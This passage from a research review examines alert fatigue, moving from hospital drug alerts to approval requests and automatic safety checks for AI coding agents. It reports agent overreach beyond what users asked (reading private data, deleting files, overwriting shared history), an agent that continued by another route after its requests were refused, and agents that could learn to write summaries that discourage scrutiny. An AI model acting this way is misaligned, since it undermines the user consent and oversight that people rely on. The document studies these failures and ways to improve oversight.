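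People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security warning after their first picture, while others saw it after 15 pictures, by which time they had dismissed 14 routine messages about their performance.

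The second group was more likely to click through the warning when it looked like the routine messages. For a request to share the user's location, the researchers' model implies that the proportion who clicked through rose from about 25 to 46 percent. The researchers detected no increase for two messages that looked different from the routine ones. They also showed some participants a picture of a duck in place of a warning. Those who saw it late responded about as fast as those who saw it early, so tiredness probably wasn't the cause of the increase.

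The task took only about five minutes, and participants may have learned where to click as well as what to ignore. Still, the result strengthens the case against using the same approval window for harmless and dangerous requests.

### Overriding alerts in hospitals

Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors, nurses and pharmacists as they work. It may warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly or remind them that a patient is due for a vaccine. Clinicians can override these alerts, and usually do. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49 and 96 percent.

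*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) describes two Saudi hospitals whose systems produced 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the systems produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Staff overrode 95 percent of all alerts, and for 38 percent they gave no reason.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are inattentive. The software uses only certain fields of the patient's record, while the doctor may know that the patient has taken the flagged drugs together for years without trouble. If only one alert in ten calls for a change, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 90 percent of them.

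*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines whether clinicians were right to override drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Reviewers judged 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode these alerts most often, and considered 68 percent appropriate. The other 158 were potentially serious mistakes that put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

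Hospital staff often blame overrides on "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two ideas. Clinicians may receive so many alerts that they can't pick out the important ones, or each alert may lose its effect as they get used to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

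Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance rates were 30 percent lower for each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, on average. Acceptance rates were also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

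These results support the first idea, though they can't prove it. Clinicians who receive more reminders may have sicker patients and better reasons to put some reminders off. A dismissed reminder may also return at the next visit, so repeats could result from overriding as well as cause it. Yearly patient numbers are also a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a particular alert appeared.

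Ancker and colleagues found little support for the second idea. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The finding seems to conflict with the app-store experiment, but these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year and may have been habituated to the whole format before the new ones arrived. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

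Responses also depend on what the person already knows. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, possibly because they have less training in pharmacology. An alert that is useful to one person may be needless for another, so an agent that asks everyone the same questions will probably annoy its most expert users first.

Timing matters in hospitals too. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Clinicians have already started a task by the time they open a chart, so this is not the breakpoint that software designers might take it for. Most of the reminders in Ancker's study appeared at that moment, which may be one reason clinicians ignored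 so many.

### Removing and ranking alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study published in 2014 in which pharmacists at a children's hospital overrode 93 percent of drug-interaction alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards, so the share they accepted doubled to 14 percent.

The acceptance rate could have risen even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. Suppose they accept 70 of every 1,000 alerts, or 7 percent, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. They will then accept 70 of the remaining 500, or 14 percent. Removing the 500 would still be worthwhile because it would save time. To show that attention improved, researchers would need to compare responses to alerts that appeared both before and after the change.

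Hospitals can also rank alerts so that only the most serious interrupt the clinician, require a written reason for overriding a serious alert, or use machine learning to hide alerts that a particular clinician is likely to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have shown each approach to be feasible.

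Learning from a clinician's past responses is the riskiest of the three. If a doctor habitually dismisses warnings about a dangerous drug combination, the software will learn to stop giving them. An agent that stops asking about actions its user always approves could make the same mistake, because the user may have approved them without reading the requests. Before hiding a type of alert, a hospital could have experts review a sample of the overrides, as the reviewers at the Harvard-affiliated practices did, and hide the alert only if nearly all the overrides were correct.

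## Usage records and trials of approval requests in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a software developer's computer. Many agents ask for approval before each command, because a command can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers therefore get a long series of requests, nearly all about something harmless, much as doctors do with drug alerts.

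### Oversight after hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 did it in more than 40 percent.

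Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn was about 45 seconds. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

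The records fit this explanation but don't prove it. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, as Anthropic notes. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were:

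| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other evidence about a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
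| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops were clarifying questions about the approach or the request. Only 11 percent were approval requests, but the table apparently leaves out the permission requests that Claude Code shows automatically mid-turn. About a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, so a higher interruption rate only partly reflects people catching mistakes.

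Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions. Under decision theory, an agent should ask more often on harder tasks if they leave it less certain of what the user wants. But the records don't show how many of the questions were unnecessary, and Anthropic warns that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments.

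People seem to supervise a smaller share of an agent's actions when the task is more complex. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when nobody was involved. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

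### Approving 97 percent of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people were approving requests without reading them.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests carelessly, since nearly all the requests may deserve approval. A high override rate is likewise weak evidence that doctors are careless. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 percent of customers' agent actions were classed as irreversible, so users who refused 3 percent of requests may have refused some for reasons other than danger.

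Plans also differ from commands in that they involve choices about how to do the work, and the agent may not know which choices the user prefers. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something else. The difference between 3 and 39 percent suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at finding flaws. In He and colleagues' experiment, few people recognized a flawed plan.

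Users' settings are better evidence that they didn't think the requests were worth answering. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

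Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default.

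### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic supported the change with a trial. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

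The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automatic check blocked 937. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Requiring the testers' approval in addition to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

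Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like habituation, as with browser warnings, but careless testers may also have been more common among those who had seen 50 requests, because people who click quickly get through more of them. The early figure is perhaps more important, because habituation can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they had seen few requests.

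The testers may have caught so few commands because the files weren't theirs and they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People also clicked through browser warnings far more often in a laboratory than in ordinary use. Developers working on their own projects would probably do better, but even if they caught three times as many commands, they would catch only about 41 percent.

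Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells the agent, had decided to change the default, and says that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose the comparison and which results to publish. The comparison was with typical reviewers under test conditions, which is a low standard.

The most important omission is how many harmless actions the check stopped, because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but been useless. Anthropic's earlier engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its staff used. That version also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate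 could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

If these rates hold, about two-thirds of the check's blocks will be warranted when 10 in every 1,000 actions are harmful, but only about one in six when 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The early version was therefore much better than the hypothetical alarm with a 5 percent false alarm rate, although most of its blocks could still be mistaken. These mistakes rarely bother the user because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

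The engineering report calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the August article says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Both can be true, since the typical reviewer in the trial was far from careful.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects. The figures also don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions.

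In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that the check would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims and preferred to run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm.

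### An experiment in which people refused more often

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) obtained a very different result. In this preregistered experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and the other seven were "overreach", such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

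One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. A third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when asked about it.

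| Overreaching action | Asked about every action | AI model filtered requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
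| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan's participants who were asked about every action refused 60 percent of the overreaching actions, or 68 percent excluding the harmless call to the airport. This is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The lack of real stakes can't explain the difference, because neither group had anything at risk.

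The requests probably explain much of the difference. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", which anyone can judge, while Anthropic's testers had to recognize when a command was dangerous. Overreach was also common in Yan's study, at 7 of 18 requests, so participants soon had reason to look for it, whereas a tester who had approved dozens of harmless commands had little reason to expect a dangerous one.

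Yan's participants also had nothing to do but supervise the agent, for about 11 minutes. They had just answered eight questions about which actions they would want an agent to take, so permissions were already on their minds. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and didn't know that their approvals mattered. In these respects, Anthropic's trial is closer to real use of coding agents. Yan's experiment shows that people can refuse unwanted actions when they understand them and expect some.

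Removing eight harmless requests didn't make people more careful with the remaining ones, since the second group refused 54 percent of the overreaching requests. This seems to count against the idea that people pay more attention when they get fewer requests. But 18 requests are too few to tire anyone, so removing some could relieve little fatigue.

People who wrote their own rules stopped only about 40 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Some who would have refused weren't asked because they had already chosen "never", but that can't fully explain the high approval rate. Of the 35 people in this group, 31 were asked about the insurance and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, that is 54 percent of the group.

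Yan couldn't determine why these participants approved more. Perhaps being asked, as their rule required, made them feel already protected. This would resemble the reduced checking that Zheng and colleagues found after clarifying questions. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so their ratings wouldn't have revealed the difference in approvals.

### Code review: habituation or earned trust?

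Developers also review code that agents write, usually as a "pull request", a set of proposed changes that someone examines before adding them to a project. *Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, making 11,429 reviews in total over seven months.

Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, an increase of 14.5 percentage points. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller increase of 6.7 points, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and the rest didn't change.

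Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think people had a growing backlog and spent less time inspecting each change. They favour habituation as the explanation, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most.

But better code would have the same effect, since people comment less on code they approve than on code they want changed. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent may also check it less closely, just as a more reliable agent should get fewer checks under Zhou and colleagues' formula. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

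The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so smaller changes probably didn't make the reviews easier. Reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Individual experience predicted approval better than the date did, which seems to count against the updates as the cause. However, experience increases with time, so the two are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would improve the code they saw.

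The study therefore doesn't show whether the reviewers' trust was deserved. Researchers could test this by counting the bugs found after approval or by planting faults in the code. Anthropic's trial is better evidence of declining attention because the right answer was always to refuse.

### How developers describe their own reviewing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

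Several interviewees described habituation to permission requests. One was concerned about permissions at first but kept getting similar requests and eventually "stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, would tell the agent to generate it without reading anything themselves. In the survey, 34 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21 percent approved them by default.

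On the other hand, 48 percent said they read requests carefully. Some of them probably overestimate their care, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. But many described being selective, which an overall approval rate would not show. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They may click through routine requests and still stop at a dangerous one, if they can recognize the danger.

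*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the dangers may not be enough. But the survey can't show cause and effect, and people who use agents most may also hear of more incidents.

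Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may approve requests out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. Refusals can also be ambiguous, because a "deny" button doesn't let users specify whether they mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all". One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. This ambiguity also matters for automatic checks, because they rely on the agent finding another route after a block.

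### Filtering requests or supporting the reviewer

Companies that make coding agents have mostly responded by asking users for approval less often. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a system much like Anthropic's. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that assesses whether the user's request justifies an action and how much harm a mistake would do. The model can open files to see what a command would run. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reasons so that the agent can try something safer.

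Cursor's model blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations. These low rates don't show that the system is safe. Gomes and McPeak tested it on more than 6,000 examples from their company's work, as well as invented dangerous cases, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it missed or how many harmless ones it stopped.

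Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think developers should put as much effort into supporting the human reviewer as into improving the agent. They extend Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to people who oversee agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving a long series of actions wears down people's attention, and leaving the work to an agent weakens the skills they need to judge it.

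They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This would raise approval rates while making oversight worse.

Their remedies include:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
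- grouping related actions so that reviewers can judge them together;
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention;
- giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument and do not test these methods. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way.

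Anthropic's trial suggests that breaks alone would not achieve much, because even if a rest fully restored testers' attention, they would catch only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Better requests might help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice data into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. This request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the report contains the full data.

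| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| Same information, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

More information made people much better at refusing unsafe requests, though they also refused slightly more harmless ones. Stating the overall effect, such as "this sends the auditor a file built from the full invoices", may have helped more than showing the full log, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

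The best version took twice as long to judge as the short description. For a developer who gets 100 requests a day, that would mean 55 minutes of reviewing instead of 27, and few would keep it up. Better requests are therefore most practical when something else has removed most of the routine ones. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the results don't show how well people would judge requests when almost all of them are harmless.

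Another approach is to make more actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that would allow it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request hadn't shown what the command would do (some reports involved both). The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It still asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because a leak can't be undone.

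Agents that could see what their commands had changed detected and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests to the user. Undoing changes works for files on a computer, but not for sent emails or payments.

Filtering and better review can work together, and neither side fully rejects the other's methods. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human involvement to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A low refusal rate alone doesn't prove reliability,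 because inattentive reviewers also refuse few requests.

The disagreement is mainly about whether people can still contribute much once an automatic check is in place. In Anthropic's trial they added almost nothing, but the commands were clearly dangerous, which a machine can detect without knowing the user. By contrast, in most of the real misses Anthropic examined for its engineering report, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (the pull request) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's shared history.

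A user can say in seconds whether they agreed to an action. An automatic check could therefore ask the user whenever an action is dangerous and the evidence of consent is indirect, and show them the instruction it was relying on. Such requests would be rare, and only the user could answer them. None of these trials tested whether users would read these requests more carefully than the ones they approve now.
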